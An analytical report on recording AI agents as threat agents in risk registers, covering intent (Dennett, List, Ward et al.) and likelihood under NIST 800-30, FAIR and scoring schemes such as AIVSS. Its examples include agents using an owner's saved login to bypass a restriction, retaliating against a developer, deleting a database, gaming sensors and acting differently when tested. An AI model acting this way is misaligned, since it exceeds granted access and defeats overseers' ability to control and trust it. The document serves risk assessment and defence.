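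When an attacker runs the AI system, the operator's intent is the right one to record. The person behind exploit_agent wanted to break into websites, and the software's actions followed from that aim. At the practice, though, the manager only wanted full appointment slots, and recording only that intent makes the agent appear harmless. Irregular uses the term "agentic threat actor" for cases like this, where an agent attacks its owner's systems although neither its designer nor an attacker directed it to.

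Sometimes nobody knows what an AI agent's owner wanted. Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) quotes a software developer who rejected an AI agent's code. The agent then published an article attacking the developer, who said the agent was autonomous and its owner unknown. One reader objected that nobody can tell whether it was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The owner may have ordered the attack or may only have asked the agent to get its code accepted, so any entry for the owner's intent would be a guess.

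A goal inferred from behaviour explains why the scheduling agent used the old account and suggests what it might try next. But the analyst can get the goal wrong, because the same actions often fit several. An inferred goal adds nothing when a program crashes or follows a fixed script, and it misdescribes an agent that is carrying out an attacker's hidden instruction.

The AI system's role determines what to record as intent in most cases. If it is a tool or a path, the analyst should record the attacker's intent. If it is the threat agent, the analyst should record the inferred goal and put the operator's goal in a separate field. The accident entry is still correct for breakdowns and honest errors. If the evidence doesn't favour any particular goal, "unknown" is a better entry than "none".

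### Dennett's intentional stance

It isn't obvious that software can have goals. Dennett (1971) approached this question in *Intentional Systems* by describing three ways to predict a chess computer's moves.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting chess moves but useful for predicting breakdowns, such as when a computer loses power. Someone who takes the design stance works from the program and assumes that it runs as designed. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, then works out the most rational move. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best way to predict the computer's moves was to treat it as a rational player.

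All three stances are useful for the scheduling agent. If the front-desk computer loses power, the agent stops. The email tool blocks mass mailings because a programmer set a limit. After the block, the agent's behavior is much easier to predict from the goal of filling a slot than from the billions of numbers inside the model.

Dennett considered the choice of stance practical, and a person can change stance with the job. An opponent takes the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance. The choice doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. A person who dislikes the word "beliefs" can say "information-store" instead and make the same predictions. Those predictions fail if the person has assumed the wrong goal or the design has a flaw, and predictions that work in familiar situations may not work in new ones.

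### List's comparison with companies

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with organised groups such as companies, courts and states. List defines an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are, has states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. For example, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some goes to the kitchen.

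List argues that companies are agents because economists and other social scientists can't make sense of what a company does without treating it as an agent with goals. The argument assumes that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, as with gravity. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street aren't an agent by this test, because attributing a goal to the crowd explains nothing. Simple software fails the same test, so it doesn't belong in the threat agent column. If a program sends reminders at nine every morning, its timetable explains everything it does, and we don't have to attribute a goal to it.

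Dennett and List disagree about what successful prediction proves. For Dennett, a system that people can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it is an intentional system by definition. List treats the success as evidence that the system has those states, a conclusion that later research could overturn. The analyst doesn't have to settle this, but should keep the evidence with the entry so that somebody can correct the entry later.

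The comparison helps because analysts already attribute goals to organisations. NIST's adversarial sources include competitors and nation-states, and an analyst can write that a competitor wants the practice's patient list without claiming that the company has feelings. List distinguishes agency from consciousness and from moral agency, which requires the ability to judge right and wrong. An animal, for example, can pursue goals without being morally responsible.

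Companies consist of people who have intentions of their own, and AI systems don't. List accepts this difference, since people only design an AI system and put it into operation. Some philosophers doubt that even companies have real intentions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts List with Velasquez, who holds that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If Velasquez is right, this matters very little to a risk analyst, because an as-if goal is enough for choosing a defence if it predicts the threat agent's next step.

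### Ward and colleagues' definition of intention

Neither Dennett nor List explains how to tell which goal a particular action served. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes the legal philosopher Duff's definition of intent, under which an agent intends an outcome when it wants that outcome, believes that an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. An analyst can't observe an AI system's wants or beliefs directly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by comparing actions.

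Under one definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In an example from the same source, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

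The steps a system takes to reach its goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to operate the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if someone else were certain to do it.

The formal version compares two policies, or rules for what to do in each situation. One is the policy that the agent followed, and the other is an alternative it could have followed. The value of a policy is how well it serves the agent on average, given what the agent believes. The agent intended an outcome if:

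*value of the policy it followed ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome supplied*

"Supplied" means that the outcome occurs just as it would have under the policy the agent followed. To exclude side effects, an outcome doesn't count as intended if a smaller set without it already satisfies the comparison. An outcome that the agent believed it couldn't affect doesn't count either.

Suppose a receptionist asks the scheduling agent whether a patient's insurance covers a crown. The answer is in a contract that only the practice owner may open. The agent finds the owner's saved login, opens the contract and answers the question. Using the login also signs out the owner, who is at home and halfway through the payroll.

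Suppose the answer is worth 10 points to the agent and the trouble of using the login subtracts 1. The policy it followed is then worth 9, and the alternative, doing nothing about the restriction, is worth 0. If the agent could open the contract with its own account, the alternative would be worth 10. That is more than 9, so the agent intended to get the contract. If the owner were signed out anyway, the alternative would still be worth 0, so the agent did not intend to sign the owner out. Supplying both outcomes would also make the alternative worth 10, but the contract alone is enough, so the further condition excludes the sign-out.

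Researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to formalize it "the road to hell". Ward and colleagues' definition suits a risk analysis because it leads to a test an analyst can carry out.

### Testing for means and ends

Nobody can read point values directly from a real AI system, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when someone else supplies that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always does what serves it best, however its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. Real models meet these assumptions only roughly, so a test result is evidence of a goal but doesn't prove it.

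To apply the test, the practice's supplier repeats the insurance question with a copy of the agent, changing one thing at a time. The results might look like this:

| What the supplier changes | Runs in which the agent uses the owner's login |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 of 20 |
| The agent's own account can open the insurance contract | 0 of 20 |
| The receptionist's question already includes the answer | 0 of 20 |
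| The owner is already signed out | 14 of 20 |
| The agent's own account can open an unrelated contract | 13 of 20 |

The breach no longer occurs when the contract is freely available, so the breach was a means and not an end. If the agent also doesn't try to open the contract when the question includes the answer, then the contract was a means too, and the end was to answer the receptionist. Signing the owner out was a side effect. The control with the unrelated contract makes it unlikely that the agent was just reacting to any change in its permissions.

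Although Ward and colleagues would call the breach intended, the analyst should record means and ends separately because they lead to different predictions. The agent still has a reason to look for another way in if the practice deletes the saved login, but not if the practice supplies the answer.

If the agent had kept using the login after its own account gained access to the contract, the breach might have served another purpose. But the agent might also not have noticed its new access, so the supplier should check what the agent did after signing in.

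Zero breaches in 20 runs doesn't prove that the rate is zero, because a true rate of about 14 percent would produce that result one time in 20. An agent may also have several reasons for one action. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. If providing any single outcome fails to stop the breach, the supplier should try providing two or more together.

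The test can also mislead if the change affects the system's behavior for some other reason. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A better explanation is that the added sentence revealed what the text was about, or made harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. The supplier should therefore change the agent's permission without adding a message about confidential contracts.

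A goal attributed to a system can be wrong and still fit all the evidence until conditions change. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent seemed to be after the coin. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had never been pursuing the coin.

The definition covers only direct intent. Some legal definitions also include indirect intent, which covers side effects that were almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. The analyst should therefore record serious side effects and any sign that the system could have foreseen them, even when the test shows they weren't the goal.

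### Schneier on harmful shortcuts

The security specialist Bruce Schneier has argued that an AI system can cheat without meaning any harm. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he predicted that AI systems would become hackers, finding and exploiting weaknesses in social, economic and political systems. *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2021) quotes his reasoning that engineers who design a car's software to cheat an emissions test, as Volkswagen's did, know that they are cheating. An AI system asked for the best performance that still passes the test might produce the same design without any concept of cheating or of the harm to others.

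Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* gives a smaller example, a robot vacuum cleaner that found a way to hit the furniture without setting off its bumper sensors. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), Schneier blames the instructions, arguing that people never list every exception to what they want. He compares such instructions to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Raghavan and Schneier's *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) applies the argument to a company's AI agent that deleted the company's database and all its backups in April 2026 while trying to fix a problem in a routine task.

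Part of Schneier's 2021 argument no longer holds, because METR's tests and the Hugging Face attack showed that AI systems can represent a rule and still break it. His main point still holds, since representing a rule is different from wanting to hurt somebody. The analyst should record separately whether the system had represented the rule and whether it had a hostile aim.

Schneier's examples also show why to record the goal that fits a system's behaviour rather than the one its owner intended. The vacuum cleaner's owner wanted it to avoid furniture, but it behaved as if its goal were to avoid triggering its sensors. An analyst could predict the collisions only from the second goal.

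### Intel's classes and motivations

Intel's library is more flexible than NIST's scale, but the scheduling agent falls between the library's hostile and non-hostile classes. Its original goal was to fill appointments, so it isn't hostile. But it used the old account as a deliberate step in its plan, and nothing suggests that it intended to protect the practice's assets, as Casey's non-hostile agents do. "Non-hostile" is the closer label, provided the analyst adds that the breach was a means to a goal.

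The original library left out motivation because Intel believed its defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money. Casey (2015) explains in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* why Intel changed its mind. Criminals who want profit take what they can easily sell, while people who want fame ignore assets that would bring them no attention. Motivation also affects how long an attack lasts, since a spy with strong beliefs may work quietly for years but a vandal soon loses interest.

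The 2015 paper states that "threat agents are human," and most of its ten motivations are human too, such as disgruntlement, notoriety and personal financial gain. It also states that a motivation need not be hostile, and it includes "accidental" in the list. None of the ten describes finishing a task by forbidden means. Casey reserves the motivation "unpredictable" for bizarre events with no apparent purpose and warns against using it as a default, so it does not fit the scheduling agent, whose purpose was plain from its task.

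The paper's most useful idea is to record an organisation's motivation separately from that of the individual who works for it. Intel was surprised by how much this mattered. The organisation's motivation determines the target, while the individual's strongly influences the harmful action. This may explain why earlier attempts to predict attacks from organisations' motives failed. The same division works for an operator and its AI system. The manager's goal explains why the agent was writing to patients, and the agent's inferred goal explains why it used the old account.

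### Objections to treating software as an adversary

Attributing intent to software can look like anthropomorphism. Ward and colleagues cite a warning by Shanahan against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for AI systems. Dennett conceded that the intentional stance is a kind of anthropomorphizing but called it "conceptually innocent", because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to the system. An analyst who expects the scheduling agent to resent a warning, or to fear losing its job, is also attributing emotions to it. Dennett's reply therefore works only if the analyst uses the attributed goal to make testable predictions.

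List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level wrong. On this view, calling the software an algorithm doesn't rule out describing it as having intent. Human beings are physical systems too, but we don't explain an election by listing the voters' brain states.

Another worry is that people will escape blame. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that giving AI systems legal personhood would spread responsibility so thinly that the law would lose much of its force. Companies can already misuse limited liability, and similar protection for AI would make this worse. That is a good argument against legal personhood, but an entry in a risk register gives the system no legal status. List also insists that people stay responsible to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed the system, and that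 nobody should escape liability because "the algorithm did it".

List suggests that future AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, because the blame that individuals deserve may fall short of the harm. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, yet in List's view the courts never held anyone adequately responsible. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility or somebody else accepts it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that the demand for "moral" AI is too onerous. A risk analyst can leave this dispute open as long as every entry names an accountable person.

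A more technical objection is that a model lacks a stable identity. It can run as a thousand copies, and a new prompt can give each copy a different goal. Ward and colleagues demonstrated the effect of a prompt by instructing GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It steered a conversation about breakfast towards the word and stopped when the user mentioned a banana first, but kept trying when the user said "apple". The objection is therefore right about models, but it is weaker for an AI system, which includes the instructions and tools as well as the model. List likewise attributes agency to the whole system rather than to the computer that runs it.

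The analyst also doesn't need every copy to behave identically. Intel's archetypes describe classes of people, and Casey accepts that a few members of a class may have other motivations. A result such as 14 breaches in 20 runs describes a class of copies in the same way. List cites experiments by Gurnee and Tegmark in which models' representations of places and dates stayed stable across prompts. That is some evidence that models hold stable information, but not that they have stable goals, so the analyst should repeat the test whenever the instructions change.

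A model may also be playing a role. It has learned from a great deal of fiction, and a prompt about a ruthless assistant may lead it to act like one. This makes no difference to the patients whose addresses it exposes, but it does affect predictions of when the model will do so again. The supplier can test for this by removing the role from the prompt while keeping the task and the obstacle. If the breaches stop, the analyst should record the role as one of the conditions that produce them.

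Intel has never required an adversary to be deterrable, so an AI system can qualify even if it can't fear prison. Intel's library includes an "irrational individual" whose only listed motivation is "unpredictable", and the threat of punishment may not stop such a person. AI systems also respond to some measures that resemble deterrence, such as the operator's note that kept Claude Opus 4.7 away from a real company's system, but nothing shows that they do so out of fear. Deterrence still matters when the analyst assesses existing defences. A legal warning on a login page may deter a receptionist, but the analyst shouldn't assume that it works on an AI agent without testing it.

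### Wording the entry

The entry should state what the system did and what its behaviour depended on. For the insurance contract, it might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI system | Scheduling agent, with the model version, instructions and tools used in the test |
| Operator's goal | Answer patients' questions about insurance |
| Accountable person | Practice manager |
| Goal inferred from behaviour | Answer the receptionist's question |
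| Means | Opened a restricted contract with the owner's saved login |
| Side effect | Signed the owner out during the payroll |
| Sign that the step was off limits | The document system had refused the agent's own account |
| Hostile aim | No evidence found; the test did not look for one |
| Basis | Login used in 14 of 20 runs, and in 0 of 20 when the contract was available |

A note at the top of the register can define "goal" once for every row: "A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour depended on in tests or logs. Calling it a goal does not imply consciousness, feelings or moral responsibility." *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly describes Ward and colleagues' definition as "behavioral rather than mentalistic".

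Verbs can also attribute an attitude for which the analyst has no evidence. "The agent defied the owner" does this, while "The agent used the owner's login to open the contract" describes only an action and its purpose. If the agent mentioned the restriction in its reasoning, the analyst can write that instead of writing that the agent knew the contract was off limits.

The practice should also avoid entering "very low" on NIST's intent scale, because that level describes a minor vandal and would change the likelihood score. The practice can instead add its own value, such as "goal-directed, no hostile aim found".

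## Estimating likelihood, with a worked example

In NIST's method, the entry for intent also affects the estimated likelihood of an attack. The effect is easier to see in an organisation larger than the dental practice, because an AI system that does more work shows rare behaviour more often.

Suppose a software company gives its staff an AI assistant that finds files, edits documents, and writes and runs code. It handles 20,000 tasks a month. When it meets a restriction, such as a folder it isn't allowed to open, it nearly always stops or asks for help. About 24 times a year, it tries to get round the restriction instead. One in ten of these attempts succeeds, which makes about 2.4 successes a year. No outsider is involved, so the assistant is the threat agent. All these figures are assumptions.

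### The adversarial route

NIST's 2012 guide, Special Publication 800-30, gives three steps for estimating likelihood. The analyst rates how likely the event is to start, then how likely it is to do harm once it has started, and combines the two ratings. The scale for the first step depends on the kind of threat source.

| Level | An adversary starts the event | An error, accident or act of nature occurs | The event does harm once it starts |
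|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Almost certain | Almost certain, or more than 100 times a year | Almost certain |
| High | Highly likely | Highly likely, or 10–100 times a year | Highly likely |
| Moderate | Somewhat likely | Somewhat likely, or 1–10 times a year | Somewhat likely |
| Low | Unlikely | Unlikely, or less than once a year but more than once in 10 years | Unlikely |
| Very low | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely, or less than once in 10 years | Highly unlikely |

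Under the guide, analysts should also not expect an adversary to start an attack unless it is actively targeting the organisation. The assistant is working on a task from an employee and is not targeting the company, so its rating for the first step is "very low".

The second step is to assign a level to a 10 percent chance of success. The natural choice is "low", which runs from 5 to 20 on the guide's 100-point scale. The match is rough, because NIST describes its likelihoods as scores based on evidence and judgement, not as statistical probabilities.

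The third step uses this table.

| Likelihood that the event starts | Harm very high | Harm high | Harm moderate | Harm low | Harm very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

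The analyst combines "very low" and "low" into "very low", the lowest possible rating, even though the assistant attempts the action about once a fortnight.

The rule about targeting doesn't fit well with the rest of the guide, which lists attacks with no particular victim, such as hiding malware in popular free software. An analyst who set the rule aside could reason that a source making 24 attempts a year is almost certain to make at least one. The first rating would then be "very high" and the overall likelihood "moderate". The tables can therefore accommodate the assistant, and the low rating comes from the guidance on using them.

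### The non-adversarial route

If the analyst treats the assistant as a source of accidents, the first rating depends on frequency. Twenty-four attempts a year is between 10 and 100, so the rating is "high". Combining this with a "low" chance of harm gives an overall likelihood of "moderate".

NIST then combines likelihood with impact to get the risk level. If a success would typically do serious but not crippling damage, the impact is "moderate" on NIST's scale.

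| Step | Adversarial route | Non-adversarial route |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that the event starts | Very low | High |
| Likelihood of harm once it starts | Low | Low |
| Overall likelihood | Very low | Moderate |
| Impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Risk | Very low | Moderate |

The two routes give different ratings because the adversarial rating depends on whether the assistant is targeting the company, while the non-adversarial rating depends on how often the event happens. For an assistant with a long record of work, frequency is the better guide to likelihood.

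The non-adversarial route has a different weakness when the company adds a safeguard. NIST applies threat shifting, or adapting to a defence, only to adversaries. Its template for accidents has no column for capability, so a reader of the record gets no warning that the assistant may find a way around the safeguard.

Suppose that 60 percent of the successes depend on saved passwords and 40 percent on an old shared folder. That makes 1.44 successes a year through passwords and 0.96 through the folder. The company then deletes the passwords. If the assistant, like a faulty disk, didn't look for another route, 0.96 successes a year would remain. But if it finds the folder in half of the cases where it would have used a password, another 0.72 successes occur, for a total of 1.68. The safeguard then prevents 0.72 successes a year, half of the 1.44 the company expected.

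### Problems with combining the levels

The result also depends on how the analyst defines the event. Suppose the event is a successful bypass instead of an attempt. A bypass happens 2.4 times a year, which is "moderate", and it is almost certain to do some harm, which is "very high". The table combines these ratings into "high", whereas the same facts gave "moderate" when the event was an attempt.

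FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises this part of the table using the example of an attack that knocks a website offline. The table combines a "moderate" likelihood of attack and a "very high" likelihood of success into a "high" likelihood of loss, but a company can't suffer more losses from attacks than there are attacks. The institute promotes a competing method, but its objection is sound. It holds even though NIST describes likelihood as a score, because the levels have the same names and number ranges at each step.

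The institute suggests multiplying the low ends of the two score ranges, then the high ends, and taking the midpoint of the results. For the assistant, "high" (80–95) and "low" (5–20) give a range of 4 to 19 percent, with a midpoint of 11.5, which is "low". On the frequency scale, "low" means less than once a year, but the assistant succeeds 2.4 times. The correction works for an event that can happen only once in the period, but it understates how often a recurring event happens, because a score of 95 cannot represent 24 attempts.

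NIST allows an organisation to replace its table with the higher of the two ratings, the lower, a weighted average, or only one of them, as long as it makes the rule explicit. For the assistant's non-adversarial ratings, taking the higher gives "high" and taking the lower gives "low". A register entry that gives only the final level leaves out most of what a reader needs to check it.

### Calculating with FAIR

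Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) avoids some of these problems by using frequencies and probabilities instead of levels. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the standard that defines FAIR's terms, divides the frequency of loss into factors that an analyst can estimate separately.

| FAIR factor | Meaning | Value for the assistant | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often the threat agent comes into contact with the asset | 4,800 restricted tasks a year (2% of 240,000) | Assumed |
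| Probability of action | The chance that it acts against the asset after contact | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Threat event frequency | How often it acts | 24 attempts a year | Calculated |
| Vulnerability | The chance that its capability exceeds the strength of the controls | 10% | Assumed |
| Loss event frequency | How often it does harm | 2.4 successes a year | Calculated |

Here "contact" means that a task brings the assistant up against a restriction. The whole calculation is one line:

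*240,000 tasks × 2% restricted × 0.5% attempted × 10% successful = 2.4 successes a year*

If the successes are independent of each other, the company has about a 91 percent chance of at least one in a year.

FAIR doesn't require a threat agent to be hostile. One of The Open Group's examples is a technician who trips over a power cord. In FAIR, a tornado that reaches a house always acts on it, but a "thinking" agent may not. The standard counts humans, animals and artificially intelligent programs as thinking agents, but describes the programs as "extensions of their human creators". That description fits software such as exploit_agent, which an attacker built to break into websites, but not the company's assistant, whose developer and operator never chose the harmful step. The calculation still works for the assistant, because it uses only the probability that the assistant acts.

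According to The Open Group, the probability of a deliberate act depends on how valuable the act seems to the agent, how much effort the agent expects it to take, and how likely the agent is to be caught and suffer for it. An employee who can't open a folder may give up because finding another way would take all afternoon, but the assistant might try ten ways in a minute, so effort may deter it much less. The company also can't assume that fear of being caught deters the assistant at all. It can test each factor by changing the task and counting the assistant's attempts.

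FAIR measures capability and resistance as percentiles. A password that resists 80 percent of attackers has a strength at the 80th percentile, so only the most skilled fifth get through. Percentiles make less sense for an assistant whose copies all have nearly the same skill. A success rate of 10 percent more plausibly means that a tenth of the company's restrictions have a weakness the assistant can find. The successes would then recur in the same places, and someone who reviewed two or three could learn where the others will be. FAIR also lets the analyst estimate vulnerability directly as the share of attempts that succeed, which is simpler here.

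### Ranges and costs

A single figure such as 2.4 looks more certain than it is. The Open Group recommends reporting a range and warns against tools whose results are more precise than their inputs. A range for the assistant might look like this, where every input is again assumed.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that meet a restriction | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Restricted tasks with an attempt | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
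| Attempts that succeed | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Successes a year | 0.12 | 2.4 | 14.4 |

The highest figure is 120 times the lowest. Both are extreme cases that require all three inputs to be wrong in the same direction. The attempt rate contributes the most to this range, because its high estimate is ten times its low one, so the company should spend its testing budget on that input.

FAIR measures risk in money as well as frequency. Suppose that each success costs $2,000 in staff time, and that 2 percent of successes also expose customers' data and cost another $200,000 in legal fees and lost business. The average cost per success is then $6,000, and the expected cost is $14,400 a year. In most years, however, the company will pay around $5,000, and about once in 21 years it will also pay the $200,000. The Open Group describes this pattern as typical of losses from information systems, most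 of which are small while a few are very large.

### What testing can establish

The company can test the assumed attempt rate by running copies of the assistant on tasks that they can complete only by getting past a restriction. Suppose it runs 600 independent trials and sees no attempts.

To find how high the true attempt rate could still be, the analyst looks for the rate *p* at which 600 trials would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no attempts. The chance of no attempts is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.5 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing three by the number of trials is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

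That bound equals the rate assumed in the worked example. An assistant could therefore get a perfect test result and then make 24 attempts a year.

| Restricted trials without an attempt | 95% upper bound on the attempt rate | Attempts a year at that rate | Successes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 234 | 23 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 24 | 2.4 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 2.4 | 0.24 |

Each trial must be a task that involves a restriction. If only 2 percent of tasks do, the company would need to run 30,000 ordinary tasks, or six weeks of work, to get 600 useful trials.

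Repeating the same few tasks doesn't help much either. Suppose the 600 trials consist of 30 tasks, each run 20 times. If the assistant's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the company has effectively tested only 30 situations, and the upper bound is closer to 10 percent.

The success rate needs a separate test, because it can't be measured if the assistant never tries to get past restrictions. The company can instruct a copy of the assistant to try and count how often it succeeds. If 20 of 200 attempts succeed, the true rate probably lies between 6 and 15 percent. This figure may be too high for ordinary work, because an assistant told to get past restrictions may try harder than one that is only trying to finish a spreadsheet.

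### Why tests may not match real use

All these bounds apply only to the test conditions. In real use, employees write their own instructions, and some will tell the assistant not to give up. A session may last for hours and fill with earlier failures. The real restrictions also differ from those a tester thought to include.

An assistant may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Some of Anthropic's models behaved worse when they wrote that a situation was real, and others behaved worse when they wrote that it was fake, so the company can't know whether to adjust its test result up or down.

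The testers may also miss some attempts. If their monitoring catches only 80 percent of attempts, the upper bound from 600 clean trials rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 percent. The error could be much larger if the monitoring is designed to detect stolen passwords and the assistant uses a method nobody thought of.

NIST mentions that an organisation can deal with such uncertainty by assuming the worst case or by assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. Neither approach suits the assistant, because the worst case would be the same for every capable system, and an event may have gone unobserved only because the monitoring missed it.

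Logs from real use are a better check on the estimate. At 24 attempts a year, the company should find about 12 in six months of logs. If it finds none, either the estimate is wrong or the logs miss attempts. To find out which, the company can have a specialist stage a few attempts and check whether they appear in the logs.

### Why copies of one model fail together

FAIR's calculation is simplest if events are independent. The Open Group says it assumes that its risk factors are "independently identically distributed", which roughly means that no value influences another and all come from the same distribution. This is a reasonable approximation for a thousand employees with different habits and levels of patience, because one employee becoming careless doesn't make the others careless.

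A thousand copies of the assistant share the same model, standing instructions and tools, so a supplier update can change all of them overnight. They may also read the same misleading document or rely on the same faulty connection.

As a hardware precedent, NIST's list of accidental events lists a single disk error separately from a "pervasive disk error", in which many disks fail because the organisation bought them at the same time from the same supplier. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of individual disks would badly underestimate the chance of losing several at once.

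For the assistant, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an update at the start of the year multiplies the attempt rate by ten and that nobody notices. The other inputs stay the same.

| Case | Probability | Successes in the year | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful update | 95% | 2.4 | 2.28 |
| Harmful update | 5% | 24 | 1.20 |
| Average | | | 3.48 |

The rare case accounts for about a third of the expected successes, although it has only a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. A company that tested the current version perfectly but ignored updates would leave that third out of its estimate.

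The average also doesn't show how much the number of successes could vary from year to year. If the assistant's successes were independent and averaged 3.48 a year, the chance of 15 or more in one year would be about four in a million. With the possible update, the average is the same but the chance is nearly 5 percent, which is high enough that the company needs to prepare for such a year.

NIST's guide warns that when several risks materialise together, or one materialises repeatedly, the total harm can exceed what the organisation assessed for each. It also recommends giving higher priority to risks that are likely to set off others. But its likelihood levels are too coarse to show the change in this example. A harmful update would raise attempts from 24 to 240 a year and the first rating from "high" to "very high", but the overall likelihood would stay at "moderate". This is a good reason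 to write the expected number of successes beside the level.

One advantage of shared behaviour is that the company can easily detect a change in all the copies. The assistant normally makes two attempts a month. At that rate, seven or more attempts would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 200. After the harmful update, the assistant would make about 20 attempts a month, so it would reach seven in about ten days. If the company then restored the old version within a month of the update, there would be about 4.2 successes that year instead of 24, and the average across both cases would fall from 3.48 to 2.49.

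### Scoring schemes for AI agents

Many companies lack the data to calculate a frequency, and several recent schemes offer a score instead. *AURA* (2025) rates individual actions by an AI agent. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) rates the ways an agent can fail. In March 2026, OWASP, the non-profit whose list of risks includes rogue agents, announced version 0.8 of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). Three more schemes followed that summer, in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), *Recursive Governance* (2026) and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026).

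| Scheme | What the analyst scores | Form of the result | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AURA* | Each action in its context, along several dimensions of risk | One weighted "gamma" score | Weights for the importance of each context and dimension |
| *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* | Likelihood and impact | Two ratings with five levels each | Judgement about the failure, the use, the data and existing security |
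| OWASP's AIVSS | A software flaw, ten traits of the agent, known exploits and safeguards | A score from 0 to 10 | Fixed values, some of them provisional |
| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, and a level of autonomy | A risk tier based on the average, the highest score and the autonomy level | Dimensions drawn from existing governance frameworks |
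| *Recursive Governance* | Impact from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the agent's tools | A measure of how much the agent matters to the business | The business owner sets the impact and the chief risk officer countersigns |
| *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* | Autonomy, reversibility, spread of damage and rate of policy change, from 1 to 3 | A weighted average from 1 to 3 | Each institution chooses its own weights |

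AIVSS is the most detailed of these. It starts with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard measure of how severe a software flaw is, and then increases that score to account for the agent.

*Uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of the ten traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*Final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor*

Each trait, such as autonomy or long-term memory, counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

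Suppose a weak folder permission at the software company has a base score of 5.0 and the assistant's traits add up to 5.5. The uplift is 5 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.7, so the final score is 7.7, which is "high" on the AIVSS scale. With partial safeguards, the score falls to 6.4, or "medium".

This formula doesn't include the number of tasks. The assistant would score 7.7 whether it handled 20 tasks a month or 20,000, and the score might not change even if an update made attempts ten times as common. The tool score in *Recursive Governance* similarly counts the tools registered for an agent but not how often the agent uses them. Such scores can help a company decide which agent to examine first, but they can't replace an estimate of likelihood.

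### What supports the scores

OWASP calls its value of 0.67 for strong safeguards a "provisional anchor", which the designers agreed among themselves and intend to check against experience. Since no score can exceed 10 before this value is applied, an agent with strong safeguards can never score above 6.7, which is "medium", however dangerous its other traits are. All ten of the published examples assume weak safeguards. Seven come out as "critical" and three as "high", although the underlying flaws range from 2.1 to 9.4, so the ratings give a company little help in choosing what to fix.

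OWASP also warns that its scores rank findings but don't measure how far apart they are, so users shouldn't average them across findings or give much weight to decimals. The sum of the ten traits calls for similar caution because it counts a full point for memory the same as a full point for autonomy.

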